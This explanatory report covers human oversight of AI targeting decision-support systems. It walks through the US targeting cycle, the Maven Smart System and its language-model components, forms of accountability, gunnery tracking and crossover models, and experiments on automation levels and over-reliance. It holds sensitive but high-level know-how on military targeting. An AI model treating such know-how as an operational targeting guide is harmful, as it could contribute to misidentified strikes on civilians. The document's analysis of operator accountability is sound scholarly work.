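# Automation and accountability in military targeting: what the human operator does when a machine recommends the target

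## What targeting decision-support systems do and who works with them

A targeting decision-support system is software that gathers, filters or ranks information about possible military targets, or recommends action against them, for a person who makes the decision. The operator is the intelligence analyst, weapons controller or targeting officer who works with the system's output. A commander authorises the strike.

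Armed forces have used software of this kind for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows a fixed rule, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. More recently, militaries have added machine learning, in which software extracts statistical patterns from large datasets instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such software can identify a vehicle in a satellite photograph, but it is often hard to trace how it did so.

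Nadibaidze and her co-authors also distrust the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens a person's judgement, and they see many instances in which the software appears to weaken it. The term remains in use, but it describes what designers intend. Whether a given system supports anyone's judgement has to be tested.

### One target, from first sighting to damage report

Targeting means selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's US doctrine manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes this work as a targeting cycle of six phases, some of which can run at the same time. In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to stop an enemy from firing ballistic missiles, and the target turns out to be a workshop where mechanics repair missile launchers, on the edge of a town.

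Before anyone has found the workshop, the commander sets the objectives, the priorities among kinds of target and the criteria for identifying them, and decides which subordinates may validate a target. An intelligence analyst then breaks the missile force into its parts (launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores and the roads between them) and assesses which matter most and how quickly the enemy could replace them. Satellite images show damaged launchers going into the workshop and coming out repaired. The analyst opens an electronic target folder for the building, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal notes on it. According to the Pentagon's job description, the DoD Cyber Exchange's *Joint Targeting Analyst*, analysts build the folder, senior analysts present the candidate target to other agencies and submit it for the commander's approval, and analysts write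 the damage report after the strike.

Checking has two parts, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies review whether a candidate target is what the analyst thinks it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional. Vetting every target would swamp the agencies, so a commander asks for it when there is a high risk of mistaking what a target does, or when civilians may also use it. The agencies' findings do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. Every candidate target goes through validation, in which a board or similar body checks that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire. A legal adviser, whom American forces call a judge advocate, advises on both sets of rules but does not make the decision. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected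 places, such as hospitals and schools, which they must update continuously.

The board and the lawyer work largely from the folder. If the analyst wrongly recorded the building as a missile workshop at the start, they see that error presented as fact and apply the law as though the building were a missile workshop.

Once the workshop has passed review, a subordinate headquarters nominates it for attack. Staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list and draw a line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. The commander approves the list, so a single approval can cover many buildings. A specialist called a weaponeer works out which weapon to use and how many are needed to do the required damage, and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Commanders assign the forces. The weapons crew receives its tasking order, plans the mission in detail and carries it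 out. Analysts then assess whether the workshop has stopped working. If it has not, it may go through the process again.

All of that is deliberate targeting, which staff use when they have time. If a launcher appears on a road this afternoon, they turn to dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24 hours. The same general standards of diligence apply, although the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know such a target in less detail before they strike it. The two kinds of targeting differ in when somebody finds the target, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones.

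### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software can help at any of these steps. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, sketch how a near-future system might do so. Analysts ask it to find and prioritise targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. A targeting analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. On learning that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system suggests a bomb with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The targeting officer, the commander and the legal adviser weigh the risk of letting the target escape against the added danger to civilians.

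Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Nadibaidze and colleagues take this definition, which is the usual one, from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The system in the sketch does not fire weapons, and people make the final choice. American policy makes the same distinction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support.

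They think this is a mistake because such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, the software had already determined which sites the analysts saw and in what order, which strike options existed, and which figure for civilian harm the three officials would argue over. The officials could still refuse, but they were much less able to notice a site that the software had left out or to tell that the figure was wrong.

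The distinction between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon blurs further when approval becomes routine. If an officer approves every recommendation, whatever it contains, the buildings hit are the same ones that an autonomous weapon with the same software would have hit, a little later. At the other extreme, an officer might rebuild the case for each target from the raw intelligence. Real units fall somewhere between, and organisation charts and written procedures do not show where. Engineers use scales of automation, and phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop", to describe how much a machine does before a person consents, but these terms do not describe how carefully that person checks the recommendation. Much of the argument over Gospel and Lavender, two systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, is about how carefully people reviewed what the systems recommended.

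Whether an officer is exercising judgement depends on what they would do with a bad recommendation. A high approval rate does not settle this, because good recommendations deserve approval. The distinction between systems that need a person's approval and systems that do not keeps some practical value even where approval has grown lax, because the organisation can train and equip that person and give them more time.

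### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces. Early work went into finding objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, decided to leave in 2018 after its employees protested. According to Lawfare, most users at first fed Maven's detections into the programs they already used to watch drone footage. Several organisations worked on a dedicated interface, and the prototype from Palantir, a data-integration company, largely won out. That prototype became the Maven Smart System, which many people now call Maven.

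The case for these systems starts with the volume of data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an executive of the satellite company Maxar, who said one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Without software, nobody would look at most of them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that staff spent 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analysing it.

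Maven combines data from many sources. The American command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites, and people in the industry have since put the number much higher. The sources for such a system can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, search live video and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. Everything appears on a single map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilians. Maven also compares classified databases with open sources, possibly including social media, to propose targets before and during a war, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

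In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target on the map, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. Al-Monitor (2026) describes an official showing how Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a set of options for a commander. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. That process was slow, but it meant that several people handled each detection before a strike, and any of them might have asked about it.

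CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is mostly about output. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The comparison does not include a count of wrong targets approved or caught. A headquarters can decide to spend the hours that Cukor's analysts once lost on examining each target more closely or on processing more targets.

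Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, later let users question Maven in ordinary English, run analyses on documents they upload and build assistants for particular tasks. The first model used was Anthropic's Claude. Accounts differ on how much it mattered. Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, described Claude as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that coordinated other parts of Maven and did not itself recommend targets. But Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Software that does those things influences targeting decisions even if it does not recommend targets.

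Claude is no longer used in the system. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that all of the Maven work had moved to other models months before. He added that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, saw no operational impact from the change (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). But what operators had learned about the old model's typical errors may not apply to the new one, even if the map in front of them looks the same.

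Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had over 100,000, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Every American combatant command, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, was using it by March (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard was pursuing it in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Most of these users may never work on targeting, since Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). There is no public count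 of how many approve strikes.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the enemy had moved its repairs out of the workshop a year earlier, a clinic had opened in the building, and nobody had updated the folder. The software ranked the site highly because of the old entry, a targeting officer passed it, the commander approved the list, and the crew's bomb killed patients.

Causal responsibility belongs to everyone and everything that contributed to the deaths, including the analyst, the officer, the commander, the crew and the software, which can be a cause without having a mind. Moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, is narrower because it depends on what a person knew or should have known, and could have done about it. An officer who ignored a recent photograph of ambulances at the door is in a different position from one whose screen showed only a score. Legal liability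 depends on the consequences the law attaches to the act. A criminal court would usually look for intent or recklessness and might convict nobody, while the state could still owe reparation. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for the decision, with possible consequences, and the commander may have that duty without being to blame for anything.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want organisations to name in advance one individual who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. An organisation can assign accountability this way, but it cannot assign blame before the event. If the named officer had no means of discovering the clinic, the rule would still require that officer to answer for the strike, even though it was not their considered choice.

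The log will show that the officer approved the target, but it may not record enough to judge whether the approval was a decision or only a keystroke. That depends on whether the officer had the skill and time to doubt the entry, whether the screen showed the age of the evidence, whether anyone was responsible for keeping the folder current, and how superiors treated the last person who refused a target.

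## Describing the operator's job: from aiming a gun to supervising a machine

To judge the officer's approval in the clinic example, an investigator needs to know what the officer could see and change, how long a response took, and what feedback the officer received afterwards. Engineers learned to describe people in these terms during the Second World War, for the simpler job of keeping a gun pointed at a moving target.

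### The gunner as part of the machine

On a power-driven gun, the operator turned a handle and a motor swung the barrel. Designers could calculate how the motor would behave, but the gun's accuracy also depended on the operator, whose behaviour many thought could not be calculated. In 1930 two British researchers, W. L. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, called a mathematical treatment of a piloted aeroplane almost impossible, because the pilot would change methods to suit each machine.

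The gunner's task has a simple structure. The gunner sees a gap between the sight and the target. A fraction of a second later the hand moves, the motor swings the gun, and the gap changes. The gunner sees the new gap and corrects again. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the result of each action informs the next. The delay makes aiming difficult, because the gunner is always correcting a gap that existed a moment ago. A strong correction based on old information carries the gun past the target. The gunner then pulls it back too far the other way, and the barrel swings from side to side.

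Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer at the British firm Metropolitan-Vickers, was already lecturing on the design of gun controls in 1942, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain*. He also recorded how gunners moved the handle in simulated tracking and how far off their aim was, and in a 1947 paper he proposed a "nearest linear law" for their responses. After a short delay, the speed of the hand depended on the size of the error and on how fast the error was changing. A gunner who responds to the rate of change can anticipate, starting to correct an error while it is still small. Gaines (1969), in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, counts this as the earliest study of a person as a linear servomechanism. A servomechanism is a device that uses its own error to correct itself, and "linear" means, roughly, that twice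 the error produces twice the response.

Tustin knew that the law left out the jerkiness and haphazard variation of real hand movements. He also showed that the delay alone limits accuracy, even for an otherwise ideal operator.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik was mainly interested in this jerkiness. His two papers on the human operator in control systems appeared in 1947 and 1948, after his death in 1945. According to *From gunnery to homeostasis*, by Loram, Gollee and colleagues, Craik agreed that a person aiming a gun acts as a servomechanism, but held that the person does so intermittently, making two or three small planned movements a second. Each movement is based on what the person has just seen and finishes without further correction. Craik's recordings showed that once a person had begun responding to an unexpected jump of the target, they could not respond to anything new for a short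 time.

Researchers have long argued about whether operators work continuously or in separate steps, because a practised operator blends separate movements until they look continuous. Loram and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to balance an unstable load on a screen by tapping a joystick, which forces them to act in separate steps. People tapped most often at about two taps a second, and they balanced the load slightly better this way than when they kept hold of the stick. They also coped better when the experimenters changed the joystick's sensitivity without warning. Loram and colleagues explain that between taps a person can see what the load does by itself, and so can tell a change in the machine from the effect of their own hand. They do not regard the results as proof that people who keep hold of the stick also work in steps.

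Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017) provided better evidence in *Visuo‐manual tracking*. They had 12 adults steer a dot with a joystick and fitted competing models to the movements. A model with separate corrections, each triggered when the person's prediction was wrong by more than a set amount, accounted for 77 to 87 percent of the joystick signal's power, a measure of how much it varied. A continuous linear model accounted for 8 to 48 percent. Adding random noise to the continuous model can make up the difference, but the noise then had to change from task to task in ways that earlier measurements of human noise had not shown. On balance, these results favour Craik. For a designer, this means a warning that appears just after the operator has committed to a movement may have no effect for a third to half of a second.

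### The crossover model

Crowley and Skan's objection still held, because people do change their behaviour to suit the machine. Duane McRuer, an American control engineer, and several colleagues based a model on this adaptation. They found that people adapt in a regular way, so that the person and the machine together behave much the same whichever machine is used.

When the handle's position sets how fast the gun turns, a trained operator moves the handle in proportion to the aiming error. If the handle sets the gun's position directly, the operator keeps adding to the movement as long as an error remains. If it sets the gun's acceleration, the operator has to respond to how fast the error is changing, which is harder and slower. In trials with one professional instructor pilot, the delay was about 0.14 seconds when the stick set speed and 0.43 seconds when it set acceleration.

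What these pairings have in common is the crossover model. Around a certain frequency, the operator and the machine together behave like

ω_c·e^(−τs)/s

Here ω_c is the crossover frequency in radians per second (a full cycle is about 6.3 radians), and τ is the total delay in seconds. The term e^(−τs) represents a pure delay, and dividing by s means that the response accumulates over time. The aim therefore moves towards the target at a speed equal to ω_c times the error τ seconds ago. If ω_c is 4 and the sight was one degree off τ seconds ago, the gun turns at four degrees a second. The operator and gun together closely follow target movements much slower than the crossover frequency, and barely follow those much faster.

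A high crossover frequency therefore looks desirable, and the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) recommend a fairly high one so that the operator can fix errors quickly. They also give the limit. If the operator responds too strongly for the delay, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the error. Engineers measure the distance from that point as the phase margin, an angle:

phase margin = 90° − 57.3·ω_c·τ

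A correction that lags by 180 degrees reinforces the error instead of reducing it, and the accumulation accounts for 90 of those degrees. The factor 57.3 converts radians to degrees. With ω_c at 4 and a delay of 0.25 seconds, the margin is about 33 degrees. If a slow video link raises the delay to 0.35 seconds, the margin falls to about 10 degrees. At a delay of 0.39 seconds, the margin is zero and the swings never die out.

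A target that jumps one degree to the right illustrates these numbers, if the formula is treated as exact. (McRuer's group developed it for targets that wander unpredictably.) With the shorter delay, the gun starts to move after a quarter of a second and reaches the target after half a second. It is still turning at full speed then, because the operator is responding to the error of a quarter of a second earlier, so it overshoots by half a degree. With the longer delay, it overshoots by 0.9 degrees, so after nearly a second the aim is almost as bad as when the target jumped.

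An experienced operator would make gentler corrections, which keep the gun steadier but make it follow the target less closely. To get back to a margin of 33 degrees with the longer delay from the slow video link, the operator has to lower ω_c from 4 to about 2.9. For a target whose movements are spread evenly over frequencies up to 1 radian per second, the typical error rises from about 14 percent of the target's typical movement in the original case to about 20 percent after the change, according to a rule of thumb derived from the model.

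That choice also depends on how hard the operator is willing to work. *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking* describes a substantial, variable human delay and operators who trade performance against mental workload. The crossover frequency ω_c and the delay τ can vary within the same person, so a designer who measures them on a fresh and attentive test pilot will overestimate typical performance.

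Gaines had a deeper objection to linear models of this kind. If a researcher fits one to a simple on-off switch, the switch will seem to become less sensitive as the signals get larger, although it has not changed. Some of the adaptation that researchers see in people could also come from the fitting. This limits what the formula can reveal about the operator's mind, but it matters less for predicting where the gun will point, which is what a designer needs.

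Gaines also reviewed experiments in which I. A. M. Hall, a flight researcher, had skilled pilots fly simulated aircraft that handled differently. The pilots behaved most linearly in the aircraft they liked. In sluggish ones that tended to keep oscillating, they flicked the stick between its extremes, which Hall called a "rather frantic switching" mode. Diamantides, another researcher, had seen the same behavior and thought the pilots were prodding the aircraft to find out how it responded. So the model works best on machines that are already well designed. The prodding also shows that a person with a stick can test the machine at any moment and immediately see what it does.

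### From steering to supervising

Long delays make steering impractical. An unmanned vehicle working 1,500 metres below its ship without a cable has to exchange messages by sound, which travels about 1,500 metres a second in seawater. A command and the picture of its result together take two seconds, and the operator adds a quarter of a second. By the formula above, an operator who wants the gunner's 33-degree margin has to lower the crossover frequency to about 0.44 radians per second, a ninth of the gunner's.

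The solution is to put a computer on the vehicle to make the fast corrections. The person then sets goals for the machine, watches it and intervenes when necessary, an arrangement called supervisory control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people might supervise remote vehicles, with their arms and sensors, for underwater search, recovery and handling of objects. Because fully autonomous robots were not available and failures at sea were expensive, it was more practical to add a modest amount of computing to remotely operated machines and keep people for at least the higher-level planning. The same report contains a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use to decide how much to hand over to the machine.

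Brooks and Sheridan built a system of this kind, SUPERMAN, and described it in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and supervised the machine as it carried out the well-defined ones. This division suits a robot arm closing a valve, because the valve doesn't change while the arm reaches for it. It is harder to apply to targeting, even to a seemingly well-defined subtask such as finding missile launchers in photographs, because the enemy hides and moves launchers, and a repair workshop can become a clinic.

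Engineers usually divide the supervisor's job into five functions: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn. In the missile workshop case, the commander and staff plan when they decide that launcher repairs matter and set the criteria for a target. Someone instructs the software by entering the area to search, the kinds of object to look for and the confidence score below which it discards a site. Monitoring means watching the software as well as the sites it proposes, for instance by checking whether its pictures are recent and whether one of its sources has dropped out. Intervening means rejecting a site, changing a setting or stopping the system. Learning means using experience to plan and instruct better next time.

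On a seabed job, one person can do all five functions. A targeting organisation divides them among several people, some of whom may never meet. A contractor's engineer might have set the confidence threshold months earlier, and the officer who reviews the targets might not know what it is. That officer is monitoring a machine that someone else instructed to serve another person's plan. A job description that says only "review and approve" covers monitoring and part of intervening, so whoever designs the unit has to find out who does the rest. Learning is the easiest function to leave unassigned, because daily work continues without it.

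### How the two jobs differ

A gunner who makes two corrections a second makes 1,200 in ten minutes and sees the effect of each one. Suppose an officer reviews 20 proposed targets a day and one in fifty is wrong. The officer will see an average of two wrong targets every five days, and may never learn that either was wrong. If the building was a clinic, the damage report might still record only that it collapsed. If the officer wrongly rejects a target, nobody strikes it, so there is no damage report. Other feedback, such as a lawyer's question before the strike or an account of civilian deaths after it, is late and patchy, and often reaches somebody else first.

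For the gunner, delay is only harmful, and engineers who build tracking systems rightly try to remove it. The officer at a review desk, however, uses part of the delay to check the target, by opening the latest photograph or ringing the analyst who wrote the entry. An engineer used to gun-laying may treat those minutes as lag and design them out. Evidence does get older while the officer checks it, and a mobile launcher may leave. But waiting for a slow screen to load affects the decision very differently from spending the same minutes on a second source, and a single figure for the time from detection to approval combines the two.

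Tracking also trains the operator. Crossover frequency rises with practice until it levels off, and a gunner uses the same skill in the worst moment of a battle as in every ordinary minute. A supervisor mostly practises watching, but the skill that matters in a crisis is taking over from the machine or refusing its recommendation, which the supervisor may hardly ever do. Bainbridge (1983) is a well-known critique of the tasks that automation leaves to people.

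The largest difference between aiming a gun and supervising a machine is what counts as an error. A gunner's error is a miss, with a size and direction that are visible through the sight and that two observers would agree on. An officer's error is approving a strike on a building that was misidentified in the target folder, or one where the expected harm to civilians was excessive for the military advantage. No display can show these errors the way a sight shows a miss. To flag a clinic misidentified as a military target, for example, the software would need the correct identification, and then it would not have recommended the strike.

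### What the tracking theory can and cannot predict

Plenty of military work is still tracking. Someone who holds a laser spot on a moving lorry through a drone's camera does much the same job as Tustin's gunners, usually with a longer delay. The crossover model gives the designer of the video link a usable limit on that delay. If the operator needs to work at 4 radians per second with a phase margin of 33 degrees, the total delay from the camera to the operator's hand can be at most a quarter of a second.

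The number holds only under conditions that Gaines called "restricted, but useful". The operator must be trained and pay full attention to one task, the target must move unpredictably, and the controls must not change. The model also describes averages over at least five or ten seconds, and predicts any single movement poorly. It does not cover an operator who is watching three screens and answering a radio.

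The tracking model has terms for the target's position, the error, the delay and the strength of the response, but none for whether the target is lawful. A gunner who perfectly follows an airliner therefore has an error of zero. Adding a term would not fix this, because the equation describes how closely a person follows a target after someone has chosen it. Describing the choice requires a separate account of the evidence in front of the officer, the alternatives and the authority to refuse.

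The idea of the loop still applies when the operator supervises a machine, and it is stricter than the current use of "human in the loop". In control engineering, a person is in the loop only if the results of their actions come back to them. An officer who approves targets but never learns which were wrong is one step in a sequence, whatever the regulations call the role. To close the loop, someone has to send the officer the damage reports, any later findings about who was in the building, and a sample of the refused targets with whatever analysts have since learned about them.

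## Choosing which targeting tasks to automate, and how far

A designer who adds software to the targeting cycle has to choose which tasks the software will do, and how much of each task it will do before, or without, a person's agreement. The two choices are separate. For example, software can search every satellite photograph of a province by itself and leave all decisions about strikes to people, or it can recommend a strike from evidence that people gathered by hand.

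### Four stages and ten levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work into four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the missile workshop, acquiring information means collecting photographs and intercepted calls and picking out those that may point to launchers. Analysing it means combining them to conclude that mechanics repair launchers in this building. Choosing an action means deciding whether to strike, when and with what weapon. Carrying it out means sending the orders and releasing the bomb.

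Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for undersea vehicles. Its usual modern form is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
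| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

For a weapon, the important difference is between levels 5 and 6. If the person does nothing, the strike goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

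A system can have different levels of automation at different stages, which a single overall rating would hide. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. THAAD has relatively high automation for gathering information, analysing it and selecting an action, but low automation for carrying out the action, which a person controls.

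### One building, three designs

Suppose a satellite photographs a building on the edge of a town with two long vehicles parked outside.

In a highlighting design, the software draws a box around the vehicles and labels them as possible launchers. The analyst knows only that something long was parked there when the satellite passed. To propose a strike, the analyst has to find out what the vehicles are and what the building is for, perhaps by asking for older pictures, and then write the case for it. If the analyst does nothing, the building stays off the target list. The software still influences the outcome, because a busy analyst may never look at a site it hasn't marked.

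Under management by consent, level 5 on the scale, the software labels the building a repair workshop, recommends a bomb from an aircraft already overhead, and waits for the targeting officer to approve or reject the recommendation. The officer sees a finished conclusion and whatever evidence the screen provides, and has to look for the doubtful parts, which someone who had built the case by hand would already know.

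In a veto design (management by exception, level 6), the same recommendation appears with a 60-second countdown, and the strike proceeds unless the officer stops it. The officer has the same information as in the consent design but has to find a reason to refuse before the time runs out. If a phone call takes the officer away for two minutes, the strike goes ahead, whereas the consent design holds the recommendation until the officer returns. A log that records only vetoes will look the same whether the officer read the evidence and agreed or was out of the room.

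"Human in the loop" usually means that a person has to act before the machine can. It covers both the highlighting and consent designs, so it puts the analyst who builds a case in the same category as the officer who presses "approve". "Human on the loop" means that a person watches and can step in, as in the veto design. From level 7 upwards, people usually describe the human as out of the loop. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* instead classes supervisory control and monitoring as out-of-the-loop work. One of its examples is a person who accepts or rejects a computer's actions, so by its definition the officer in the consent design is out of the loop.

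A specification is clearer if it uses neither phrase and instead states what the person must do before a strike and what happens if they do nothing.

### Information or a recommendation

The difference between highlighting and recommending matters most when the software is wrong. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested this with a simulated battle in an experiment published in 2007 and described by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo. Participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, identified the most dangerous enemy and chose a friendly unit to engage it. An information aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. Three decision aids instead ranked the pairings. One showed the full ranking, another showed the top three, and the last showed only the best. The aids were right 80 percent of the time in one condition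 and 60 percent in the other.

Correct advice improved accuracy. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, and the one that gave a single best choice helped most. Correct recommendations also made people significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids, but not with the information aid. The drop was larger with aids that were right 80 percent of the time than with those that were right 60 percent. Parasuraman and his co-authors attribute this to over-reliance, since people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

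The ranked list showed every option and still led people to the wrong one. A designer therefore can't make a recommendation safe just by displaying the alternatives underneath it. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury similarly found that imperfect advice in an air-defence task hurt performance more when the aid recommended an identification than when it gave only information about the target's status.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information to a very high level, but should automate decisions only moderately unless the software is perfectly reliable. The advice about information needs care when applied to targeting. The information aid in the experiment gave participants a list of pairings to judge for themselves, whereas software that searches a million photographs and passes on 200 gives the analyst no chance to judge the rest.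 The experiment supports presenting facts without a ranking, but it doesn't show that software can safely select which facts people see.

Nor does it follow that recommendations do more harm than good. Suppose an officer is right 85 percent of the time alone, 95 percent of the time when the software gives correct advice, and 50 percent of the time when the advice is wrong. If the software is right in a fraction r of cases, the officer's accuracy with its help is

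0.95r + 0.50(1 − r)

In this example, the officer alone is right 85 percent of the time, and does better with the software's advice once the software is right more than about 78 percent of the time. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, the officer makes 95 errors in 1,000 decisions instead of 150. The advice prevents 90 errors in the 900 cases where it is correct and causes 35 extra errors in the 100 cases where it is wrong.

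These figures are invented, but any real system involves the same calculation, and the severity of the errors matters as well as their number. If the 90 prevented errors were inefficient choices of aircraft and the 35 extra ones were strikes on misidentified buildings, the software would have made targeting worse. An enemy who learns what misleads the software can also make it give wrong advice more often than it did in testing.

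### Automating the strike itself

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested automation at every stage of a control task. Thirty people ran simulations in which the person, the computer or both monitored displays, generated options, selected one and implemented it. In normal operation, people gained most from automating implementation. When the automation failed, as it did several times, people recovered less well if they had not been implementing actions themselves.

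Two of their other results complicate the advice to keep decisions with people. Automating the selection of an option lowered workload and improved situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly. When a person and a computer generated options together, they did significantly worse than either did alone, so sharing a task is not necessarily a safe compromise.

When the automation failed in this experiment, people had to recover control of the task. In the battle simulation, the aid kept working but gave wrong advice. The battle simulation is the better guide for an officer whose software has labelled a clinic a workshop, because that officer also receives wrong advice, with no breakdown to prompt a closer look.

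*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) examined the effects of automating weapon release. Twelve pilots in a simulator followed a flight path, watched lights and gauges for faults, and searched the ground for cubes, spheres and pyramids, each requiring a particular weapon. They did the targeting by hand, let the computer find and identify the target while they controlled weapon release, or let the computer release the weapon too. They flew most accurately with full automation and least accurately with none. But they responded to the lights and gauges faster when they controlled weapon release, averaging 3.28 seconds compared with 3.81 under full automation.

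Hancock sees this as support for leaving release to the pilot. The support is weak, because pilots gained half a second on one side task and lost some accuracy in flying. Hancock also couldn't compare targeting performance statistically across all three conditions, since the computer did all the targeting in one of them. To keep the pilots attentive, Hancock had the computer choose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated run. After the fully automated run, the pilots had to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, and all but one allowed for the error. But they knew they would be asked, and the targets were shapes such as cubes and pyramids, with no disguises. The stronger reason for leaving release to a person is that the person might refuse to strike, which this experiment was not designed to test.

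### Consent and veto compared

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, came closer to comparing consent with veto. One person supervised four armed drones that had to destroy a set of targets within time limits. Commanders sent messages that changed the plan, sometimes ordering the operator to drop a target from it. Each participant had one of four aids. The simplest was a table of targets and times, and the next showed the same information on a coloured timeline. A third, which the researchers called collaborative, also marked periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested postponing a target. The most automated aid used management by exception.

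Management by exception performed best on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target by mistake. A buyer who looked only at how well the drones kept to schedule could easily choose it.

The collaborative aid performed worst, even though it left the decisions to the operator. Its timeline of predicted problems tempted operators to rearrange the whole schedule for all four drones when they needed to fix only the next few minutes, and they could not keep up. Performance did not rise or fall steadily with the level of automation. It also depended on the display, which a level number does not describe.

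### Eighteen experiments together

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, tested whether there is a general pattern. The researchers ranked the designs within each experiment from least to most automated, counting both later stages and higher levels as more automation. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A value of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better results, −1 that it always went with worse results, and 0 that there was no relationship.

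The average was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over, and −0.29 for situation awareness. More automation therefore tended to improve performance while it worked but worsen it after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall further.

The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared software for gathering or analysing information with software that also helped choose an action. The average was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This is the main statistical argument against automating recommendations when people may have to take over. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so there is very little evidence for the −0.90. Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, not its size, and most participants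 in the 18 experiments were students.

Following wrong advice is the error that matters most in the clinic case. In this analysis it counted as a sign of poor situation awareness. Of 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it got worse with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved. For a designer, the battle simulation is a clearer warning about wrong recommendations than these pooled figures.

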